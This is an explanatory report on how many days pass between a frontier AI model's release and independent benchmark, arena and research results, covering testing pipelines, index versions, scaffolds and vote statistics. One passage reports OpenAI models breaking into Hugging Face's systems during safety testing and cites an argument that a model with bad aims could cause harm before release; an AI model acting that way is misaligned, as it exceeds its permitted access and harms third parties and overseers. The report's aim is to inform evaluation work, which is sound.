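# How long independent tests of a new AI model take to appear after its release

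## What the delay is and how to measure it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what such systems can do at the time. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases one, the company publishes the first figures on its abilities, mostly as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Outsiders then run their own tests. A few finish within hours, and some academic studies take more than a year. The delay is the number of days from a model's release to the publication of a given independent result, so each model has a separate delay for every independent test published.

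The delay matters most to people who treat public results as warning signs. A hospital's security staff, for example, would like to know that a new model can break into systems like theirs before an attacker finds out. Until outside results appear, they have only the developer's figures. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists checking companies' claims and preparing governments among the reasons for outside tests, and both are harder when results come late.

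### How a model reaches the public

Developers usually release a frontier model in steps. They announce it, sometimes let a limited set of organisations preview it, add it to their own apps, and make it available through the API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to the model. Most outside testers need the API because a benchmark can involve thousands of requests, too many to type into a chat window by hand. Developers charge API users by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one.

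Sometimes a model reaches the app and the API on the same day. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in its ChatGPT Work app, its coding tool Codex and its API together on 17 November 2026, as Rojas reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). GPT-5.5 was released in stages that April. Codex users had it and paying ChatGPT users were getting it, but OpenAI said the API needed more safety work and would follow "soon". The programmer Simon Willison, who tries out each new model on his blog, reached it through a semi-official back door in Codex, which he described in *GPT-5.5, ChatGPT Images 2.0, Qwen3.6-27B* (2026).

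GPT-6 Astra is harder to date. OpenAI announced it on 3 September 2026 and gave access to a limited set of organisations. 9to5Mac noted that GPT-5.6 had started in a similar way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for that day describe Astra as "not yet generally available", but its API entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, also dated 3 September, uses the word "released". The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gives the same release date. On 4 September the head of Codex wrote that the rollout had reached Plus subscribers, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. Those subscribers still did not see the model in the ordinary chat window.

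A model's release date is the first day the general public can use it, in an app or through the API. Paying subscribers count as the general public because anyone can subscribe, but a hand-picked group does not. OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September and, by this definition, released it on 4 September. Counting from the announcement instead would add a day to the delay, which matters little for a study that takes months but can double the delay for a test that finishes in a day or two.

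### Who tests from outside

An independent result is a measurement that someone other than the model's developer has both run and published. A score that OpenAI publishes with its own launch is therefore not independent, even if another company built the test, as Cognition did with the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. Independence is also a matter of degree, because testers who want to see a model before release depend on the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that these testers "have to stay on their good side".

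Individuals are often the quickest to publish tests. Willison, who asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, got access to Astra on the afternoon of 4 September and published the drawings the same day in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (2026). Benchmark organisations such as Artificial Analysis and the research group Epoch AI publish results on larger sets of tasks soon after. Epoch AI also collects scores that others have reported, so a score may have been published before it appears in Epoch AI's tables.

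Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model ability. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in it. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different papers. In its basic form, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch AI can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. The units are a matter of choice: in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5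 at medium reasoning effort gets 150. For the question of delay, the catch is that a model with only one or two benchmark scores gives the method little to work with, so a solid ECI value has to wait for several other results.

Arenas show users answers from two unnamed models, ask which is better, and compute an arena rating from the votes. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Government testers include the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sets out the US center's draft practices for benchmark testing. Academics mostly publish in journals, and for their work the useful figure is the model's age at publication, which is the time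 from the model's release to the study's publication.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The verdict on Astra depends on whether the delay is measured to the first scores or to the broader set that followed. Artificial Analysis had published its first scores by about 4 September, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relayed a summary in which Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's general Intelligence Index. On 9 September, five days after release, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a much broader set, in which Astra scored six points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and level with the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The settings or the make-up of the index may have changed in between.

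The broader set also gave detail that no single score could. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often a model makes up an answer, was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra scored about 45 rating points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Results like these are the start of a characterization, which is a body of results good enough to show what a model can and cannot do.

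Other measurements, such as METR's time horizons, take longer because they need more elicitation, the work of finding the settings, prompts, tools and budgets under which a model performs best. The website Metavert read METR's data on 6 October, 32 days after Astra's release. Its *METR Benchmarking* records that the log was last updated on 8 May and that the data included no time horizon for Astra. A peer-reviewed study appears even later, and by then the model may have a successor. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 74 days after Astra, so a test that took eleven weeks would have described a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

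The starting point is also debatable. A tester who cannot work without an API might prefer to count from the day it opens, which is fair for judging the tester's speed. Counting from release includes the wait for the API, which suits people watching for danger, since the public is already using the model on those days. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, would start earlier. He argues, in a post that Axios quoted, that a smart model with bad aims would do harm during training or the developer's internal tests. OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing, which is some evidence for this. On this view, even a result published on release day is late. But outsiders seldom know when a developer finished training a model or began using it internally, so release remains the practical date to count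 from.

### What the days consist of

Whatever the test, the same sum describes its delay:

delay = wait for access + setup + elicitation + runs + checking + publication − head start

The wait for access lasts from release until the tester can send requests. During setup, the tester connects the model to the test software, including the scaffold, which gives the model tools and manages its steps through a task. The tester then does elicitation on practice tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), from the ten members of an international network of government testers, warns that testers must keep these tasks separate from the ones used for the final score, because otherwise they tune the model to the test. During the runs, the model attempts the scored tasks. This can take days instead of hours if a rate limit caps how many requests or tokens the tester may send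 in a given time. During checking, testers read transcripts for cheating, refusals and software faults, and repeat whatever went wrong. Publication covers the write-up and, for a journal, peer review.

Running the tests often takes only a small part of the total time. In an early account of its methods, the AI Security Institute said its lightest automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives at least one to two weeks for the whole process.

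Pre-release access is a developer's permission to use a model before the public can. A head start is the time this access gives a tester with the model before release. Suppose a developer releases a model in an app on 1 June and in the API on 5 June. One tester waits for the API, while another with the same staff and the same test has had access since 20 May.

| Stage | Days without a head start | Days with a head start |
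|---|---|---|
| Wait for access | 4 | 0 |
| Setup | 2 | 2 |
| Elicitation | 5 | 5 |
| Runs | 3 | 3 |
| Checking | 4 | 4 |
| Publication | 2 | 2 |
| Head start | 0 | −12 |
| **Delay** | **20** | **4** |
| Date of the result | 21 June | 5 June |

Twelve days of early access shorten the delay by sixteen days, because the second tester also skips the four-day wait for the API. The work takes sixteen days in both columns. With a head start of twenty days, the delay would be minus four days, or zero if the tester has to hold the result back until the model is public.

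The sum treats the stages as if they happened one after another, but in practice they overlap. Testers can write code for one part of a test while another part runs. They can also do some of the work before they have the model. The NAAIMES guidance recommends preregistration, in which a team writes and approves its experiments, and even a draft of the report, before it starts connecting the model. The delay does not include the time a team spends on this early work.

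### Two biases in a table of delays

A table of delays tends to leave out models that nobody tested, because they have no published result to list. METR warns that it may skip some releases, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. GPT-5.5 had reached users by 24 April 2026. METR's log still ended at 8 May when Metavert checked it on 6 October, so the wait for a time horizon had lasted at least 165 days.

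Leaving out models that have no results yet can make the average delay look much too short. Suppose a tester publishes results for three of five new models 5, 10 and 15 days after release, and after 120 days has published nothing on the other two. The average of the three published delays is 10 days. Counting the other two at 120 days each, the least their delays can be, raises the average to 54 days, and it will keep rising until their results appear. Statisticians call these two delays censored, meaning that only a minimum is known. The median for all five models is 15 days however long the last two take, so it is the safer figure as long as more than half the models have results.

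The gaps are also not random. Epoch AI gives priority to frontier models, as one of its staff explained in the discussion of the ECI's launch, so its coverage of smaller ones is less complete. Some prominent models lack results too. OpenAI announced Astra with a score of 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and Willison (2026) pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra* that its competitor Claude Fable 5 had no published result on that benchmark.

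A second bias arises when outsiders test a model before its release, because the version they test may differ from the one the developer releases. After GPT-6.2 launched, early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (2026). That may well be true, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and only a new test of the released version can settle it. METR labels one of its entries "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", so readers can at least see that the number is for an early version.

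Changes after release cause the same problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the API on 22 September 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An image score from those first three days has a very short delay but describes a service that no longer exists. Even if the developer changes nothing, a model can perform differently depending on which company serves it and which settings are used. According to NAAIMES, different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them allows shorter inputs. On Artificial Analysis's page for Astra, the model scores 43 at its lowest reasoning effort and 57 at its highest.

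In the invented example, suppose the developer replaces the model with an improved version on 1 June. The tester with the head start could still publish on 5 June, and a table would show a four-day delay, but the result would be for the older version. Repeating the runs and checks on the new version, and then publishing, would take nine days. NAAIMES advises testers to record the version, provider and settings behind every score, to compare their first results with the developer's scores or other published ones, and to look into large gaps. On release day the developer's scores may be the only ones published, so a test that is supposed to be independent of them would be checked against them.

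## Automated benchmark runs in the first days and weeks

Automated benchmarks are the fastest large tests of a new model. Software sends the model thousands of questions and tasks and marks most of the answers. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, outside testers published their first scores the same day. Testers can be this quick because they reuse the same software for every model, and some probably get access to the model before the public does.

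### How a run works

Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks in its Intelligence Index and explains how it runs them in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Testers first connect their software to the model's API and fix settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each token is. Unless the developer recommends another value, Artificial Analysis sets temperature to 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It lets reasoning models write as many tokens as their developer allows and limits other models to 16,384.

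The software then gives the model every task in the nine benchmarks, some of them several times.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Tries per task | Attempts | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects | 91 | 1 | 91 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 1 | 657 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 500 | 5% |
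| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source code | 132 | 3 | 396 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 66 | 3 | 198 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research on the command line | 70 | 3 | 210 | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 40 | 5 | 200 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10% |
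| **Total** | | | | **6,252** | **100%** |

Those 6,252 attempts cover one model at one level of reasoning effort, and testers often want results at five or six levels. An attempt can also involve many requests, since the model may take up to 500 turns on an AA-Briefcase task and 50 on an AutomationBench-AA task. These two benchmarks alone could need about 78,000 requests.

The attempts do not depend on each other, so a tester can run many at once. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. A hundred such tasks would take almost three days one after another, but about 40 minutes if they all ran together. In practice, the rate limit restricts how many a tester can run at once.

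Artificial Analysis's software retries a request up to 30 times if it fails for technical reasons. Staff then review every question that still has no answer, and the company does not publish results affected by persistent failures.

Most of the benchmarks use a score called pass@1, which is the share of attempts that succeed:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k) / k

Here k is the number of attempts over all tasks and repeats, and each p is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Repeating the tasks reduces the effect of chance in a model's answers, but not in the benchmark's selection of tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so a model that solves one more of them in every repeat gains 1.5 points.

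A program can check whether code passes its tests, but essays and slides need a judge, usually another language model. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis draws its judges from panels of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, to limit any bias towards models from a judge's own family. It converts the results to a rating on the Elo scale used in chess, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1 for the index.

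Testers also have to decide how to score a model that refuses a task. Claude Fable 5.1 comes with a fallback, a second model that takes over requests the first one declines. Artificial Analysis scores the two models together and labels the result "with fallback". The leaderboard for the Agents' Last Exam benchmark leaves out nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 used a fallback. OpenAI pointed this out in its announcement, which Newsroom America summarises in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Either choice is defensible, but the resulting scores measure different things.

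Epoch AI publishes more of its raw data. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) says that its testers use Inspect, a free testing library from the British government, and log the prompt, answer and score for every question. Readers can open these logs after proving they are human, a check meant to keep the questions out of future models' training data. Epoch AI said then that it would in many cases add results on the day of a model's release.

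### GPT-6.2 Astra's first nine days

Outside testers had immediate access to GPT-6.2 Astra through its API. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) appeared on release day. The model scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra and came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, it did not improve on GPT-6 Astra, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol lost three points, mainly because it left out key facts more often on one of the tests.

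The foundation ARC Prize, which builds puzzle benchmarks that are easy for people but have been hard for AI systems, also dates its scores for the model to 17 November in its *Results*. Epoch AI followed within about a day. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) mentions in passing that these two models top the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research firm SemiAnalysis took until 26 November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206 tasks from eleven fields but called it bad at software engineering. Their article covers several new models, so they may have spent some of those nine days on the others.

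| Date in November 2026 | Days after release | Outside result for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | Artificial Analysis: second on the Intelligence Index, no gain in coding |
| 17 | 0 | ARC Prize: 100% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| About 18 | About 1 | Epoch AI: among the top two on the ECI |
| 26 | 9 | SemiAnalysis: first on GDPx, weak in software engineering |

Anyone who read past the headline could see the weakness in coding on the first day, and the result nine days later made it more believable.

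Artificial Analysis almost certainly had the model early, though it does not say so in its article. Its release-day results include a benchmark of 3D scenes that human graders rate, and another that the company developed with robot arms in its own laboratory. That work would be hard to finish in an afternoon. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI's announcement cited a record on the Vals Science Index, a benchmark from the testing company Vals AI, so someone had run that benchmark before release too. Hong's article involved tests that people graded by hand, which also suggests early access.

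Release-day results seem to be common for prominent models. Epoch AI lists 16 models released between 9 June and 31 July 2026. ARC Prize has results for twelve of them, ten dated the same day as the release. The results for Grok 4.5 are dated eight days after release and those for Inkling-Small fifteen days after. The other four models are missing, but the median delay for all 16 is still zero. ARC Prize does not explain what its dates stand for, and they cannot all be publication dates, because the entry for the GPT-6 family is dated 2 September, the day before OpenAI announced Astra. Some of the real delays are therefore probably longer.

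### One model, three index scores

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's first Artificial Analysis score in its launch table on 3 September, the day before the model's release, along with praise from staff at ARC Prize and Epoch AI. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested, so at least ARC Prize had access before the release.

Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from almost nothing on that first score to six points on 9 September, mainly because Artificial Analysis changed the index in between. It published results for version 4.2 on 4 September, the day after OpenAI's announcement (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and replaced that version with version 5 in late October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

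| Date in 2026 | Index version | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | 4.1.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| 9 September | 4.2 | 53 | 47 | 53 |
| 27 October | 5 | 57 | – | – |

A company choosing between Astra and Fable 5.1 would have seen a gap of 4.5 points on 3 September and a tie on 9 September, a shift that did not require either model to change. Waiting six days was useful mainly because the new version of the index contained different tests and the longer article showed where Astra gained and lost.

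In October, Artificial Analysis removed the easier questions from its hallucination benchmark and added new ones, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. It measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Only a run of both models on the same questions can show whether GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more.

An ECI score also changes, because Epoch AI recalculates it as new results come in. GPT-5.6 Sol has 161 points in one of Epoch AI's tables and 162 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The uncertainty is much larger than that difference. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from about 159 to 164 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 141 to 158 for Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in Lee's article, 166 to 164, is therefore too small to establish which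 model is more capable.

### Developers' scores against outside reruns

If developers' own scores are accurate, people lose little by relying on them until outside scores arrive. Epoch AI checked their accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested from those released between 2023 and 2025, and compared the developer's reported score with its own.

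| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

No gap reaches three points. For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap by the standard error of its own score, roughly how much that score would vary by chance. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The largest result was 1. Epoch AI also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by asking each question many times and reporting the most common answer.

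The test could only have caught large exaggerations. The standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap was 1.1 points. That might reflect a slight tilt in the developers' favour, but if each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would be higher about one time in sixteen.

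A few later scores show the same pattern. OpenAI reported 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Artificial Analysis got 59% in one setup and 56% inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Each of these differs from OpenAI's score by about one task. The gap was much larger on AutomationBench, where OpenAI reported 41.4% and Artificial Analysis 69%. Artificial Analysis uses its own version of this benchmark, with a private set of tasks and credit for partly finished work, so the two scores aren't comparable. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in both versions.

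Two runs can also match when both scores are too high because the model saw the questions during training. Evaluators usually guard against this by keeping questions private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the foundation's competition, explains that the foundation reports top scores only on tasks it has not made public. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of version 5 of the Intelligence Index. A developer cannot easily run such tests alone, so the outside run is more valuable and a delay in it matters more.

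### When the scaffold decides the score

The widest gap of 2026 between two accurate scores for one model was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize dates GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% to 9 July, the day of the model's release. Twenty days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained the gap.

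ARC Prize's standard scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. With these changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize had chosen a plain scaffold so that every developer's model would play under the same conditions.

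ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, on games it keeps private. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features. With the second scaffold, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote saying that the setups differed. Many news reports left the footnote out, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage was among them. With the standard scaffold for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement for two months but smaller than the headlines suggested.

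ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. The standard scaffold is better for comparing models on equal terms, but the higher score is a better guide for anyone worried about what a model can do, because customers can switch on the same memory features. In July, the outside score came quickly but was much too low, and it took another twenty days to find out why.

### What a developer's choice of benchmarks leaves out

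A launch table can mislead even when every score in it is accurate, because the developer chooses what to include. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows. Claude Fable 5.1, then Astra's strongest competitor on the Intelligence Index, has a score in 17 of them, and Astra does better in 15 of those. The other 23 rows can't be used to compare the two models. Many of the gaps may have innocent explanations, since Fable 5.1 was only days old. OpenAI also published some results that were unfavorable to Astra, including its clear loss on the Intelligence Index.

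Missing scores in a launch table can hide how close two models are, as the software engineering results show. OpenAI called Astra the best model to date for software engineering, and Astra beat Fable 5.1 in all five coding rows of the launch table that had scores for both. The sixth row, Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, had no score for Fable 5.1. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis published a newer version of that index, in which the two models tied at 62. In Epoch AI's breakdown, Lee puts Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, 167 to 164, and Astra first in mathematics with 170. The three-point difference in software engineering may be noise, but neither outside tester found the clear lead for Astra that the launch table suggests.

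Nine of the 40 rows come from tests that OpenAI built for its own use, which outsiders cannot rerun without the tasks. On OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, Astra's rate was 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis measured 51%. Both figures can be right. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, so a model that knows most of the answers can still have a high rate. Someone who saw only the 4.2% would know little about how Astra handles questions it can't answer.

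The table also omits GDPval, an OpenAI dataset that Artificial Analysis adapted into its occupational benchmark. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on the adapted version. It took about 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so it may have stopped working too early. There is no evidence that OpenAI left GDPval out because of a bad result, but unless a developer lists every benchmark it ran, readers can't tell whether a missing one went badly or was never run.

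Selective reporting can make a new model look better than the old one when it isn't. Suppose the two models are equally good, and a developer compares them on 20 benchmarks. Chance moves each difference up or down, typically by three points. If the developer publishes only the five best results, they will show an average gain of about 3.6 points. That gain would mostly vanish if someone reran the five benchmarks, which would show that it was due to luck. But rerunning only those five would not reveal a real weakness on one of the other fifteen.

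Outside testers avoid this when they choose their benchmarks in advance and publish all the results. Artificial Analysis does so for each version of its index, so it published GPT-6.2 Astra's flat coding result on release day. But the company chooses the benchmarks itself, and it changed the list twice between early September and late October 2026.

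## Arena ratings from users' votes

In an arena, users write the questions and vote between two unnamed models. Testers have to wait for people to vote before they can rate a new model, however much computing power they have.

The best-known arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took the name Arena in early 2026. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its text arena, with 9,241,799 votes. It runs separate arenas for other uses, such as building websites. Users see the models' names after voting, and Arena counts only votes cast before the names appear, so that users don't choose a model just because its name is famous.

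### How votes become ratings

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model a single rating, R. The probability that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Arena's software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes together. It can therefore compare two models even if no user has voted between them, as long as votes involving other models connect them.

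A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which fits its own ratings in the same way. A lead of 400 points gives it odds of ten to one. The gaps at the top are much smaller. On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text arena by 7 points over the second model and 26 over the tenth, so it should win 51% of votes against the second and 54% against the tenth.

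People tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. Since May 2025, Arena's default ranking has corrected for this by adding terms for style to the formula.

### How many votes a rating needs

Suppose a new model gets *n* votes against opponents exactly as good as itself. Each vote is then like the toss of a fair coin, and the standard error of the model's share of wins is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or 0.5/√n. To turn this into rating points, divide it by the slope of the formula. For evenly matched models, one extra rating point raises the probability of winning by 0.25 × ln(10)/400, which is about 0.00144. So

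standard error of the rating = (0.5/√n) / 0.00144 ≈ 347/√n

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 681/√n points for n votes. An interval of ±10 therefore requires roughly 4,600 votes, and ±5 requires four times as many, about 18,500. With 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires to list a model, the interval is about ±22.

The calculation treats the opponents' ratings as known, although Arena has to estimate them from votes too. It also assumes that the model and its opponents are equally strong. If the opponents are 200 points weaker or stronger, each vote is less informative and the model needs about 37% more votes.

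Votes aren't fully independent, since one person can vote many times and popular prompts recur. When Arena tightened its filter for repeated prompts in July 2025, the filter removed about 10% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

The calculation also leaves out ties, which are common. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of votes on pairs of model answers, found that 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". Counting all of these as half a win for each side makes the interval about a fifth narrower than the formula gives, while discarding them makes it about a quarter wider.

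Even so, the formula gives intervals close to those Arena publishes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reprints Arena's intervals every week, and its *AI大模型周榜* (2026) has the figures for 22 November.

| Model | Votes | Published interval | 681/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,262 | ±10 | ±10.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5,216 | ±9 | ±9.4 |
| Muse Wonder | 16,158 | ±6 | ±5.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27,193 | ±5 | ±4.1 |
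| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84,188 | ±3 | ±2.3 |

The published intervals are a little wider for models with many votes. One likely reason is that Arena gives less weight to votes on models that appear often, which it acknowledges widens the intervals. Claude Opus 5.5 still had an interval of ±6 with 18,286 votes, so reaching ±5 probably takes closer to 20,000.

An interval of ±9 can cover many places in the ranking. Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503 points, but by Arena's method for turning intervals into ranks, it could have been anywhere from third to below tenth.

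### From votes to days

IT之家 printed a table a week before that one. Between the two, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained 6,414 votes, Meta's Muse Wonder 3,462 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 2,663. At those rates, a model starting from zero would need the following times.

| Speed of | Votes per day | Days to ±22 | Days to ±10 | Days to ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 916 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Muse Wonder | 495 | 2 | 9 | 37 |
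| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 380 | 3 | 12 | 49 |

A rough rating thus takes one to three days, and a fairly precise one takes three to seven weeks. New models may get votes faster at first, since Arena mentioned showing new and leading models more often in its rules dated 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). But votes can also stop. Gemini 4 Carbon entered the table in first place with 4,273 votes and had 11 fewer a week later, and its interval stayed at ±10. Arena had apparently stopped showing it to voters.

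Ratings for specialised uses take much longer. Arena has a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which made up 5.5% of all prompts when the ranking launched in November 2025. If that share still holds, an expert rating with an interval of ±10 would take three months at the rate Argon received votes and seven at Kimi's rate. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) showed one small category that December in which the top model had 179 votes and an interval of ±47, so its true rank could have been from 1st to 38th.

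### Ratings on release day

Arena's log lists the date each model joined a leaderboard. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) copies the entries for November, including those for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Release | Days to web-development rating | Days to text rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 1 | 22 |
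| GPT-6 Astra | 4 September 2026 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September 2026 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1 | 2 |

These are well-known models, so the delays for others may be longer. The two or three days for the latest text ratings fit the speeds above, but a rating on release day almost certainly needs votes from before the release. GPT-6.2 Astra's web-development rating probably also needed such votes. By 22 November the model had 1,913 votes there, fewer than 400 a day since its release, so it is unlikely to have collected the required 1,000 in one day.

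Developers can get votes before release by testing a model under a code name. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena adds the unreleased model under an anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws it sooner, gives the developer the results in private, and removes the model. If the developer then releases it, Arena can publish a rating straight away because, like benchmark testers with pre-release access, it has done most of the work before the delay starts to count. The practice is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 such tests, alongside about 400 public models.

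Since September 2025, Arena has marked these ratings "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. Arena sometimes discards early votes. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four arenas, including the one for code, using only votes from 1 July onwards, which removed the first three weeks of votes after the model's release.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

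Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in the arena ranking almost immediately after Meta released it in early April 2025. Users were confused because they didn't find it better than models ranked below it. According to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the rating belonged to a variant "optimized for conversationality", and Meta had released a different one to the public.

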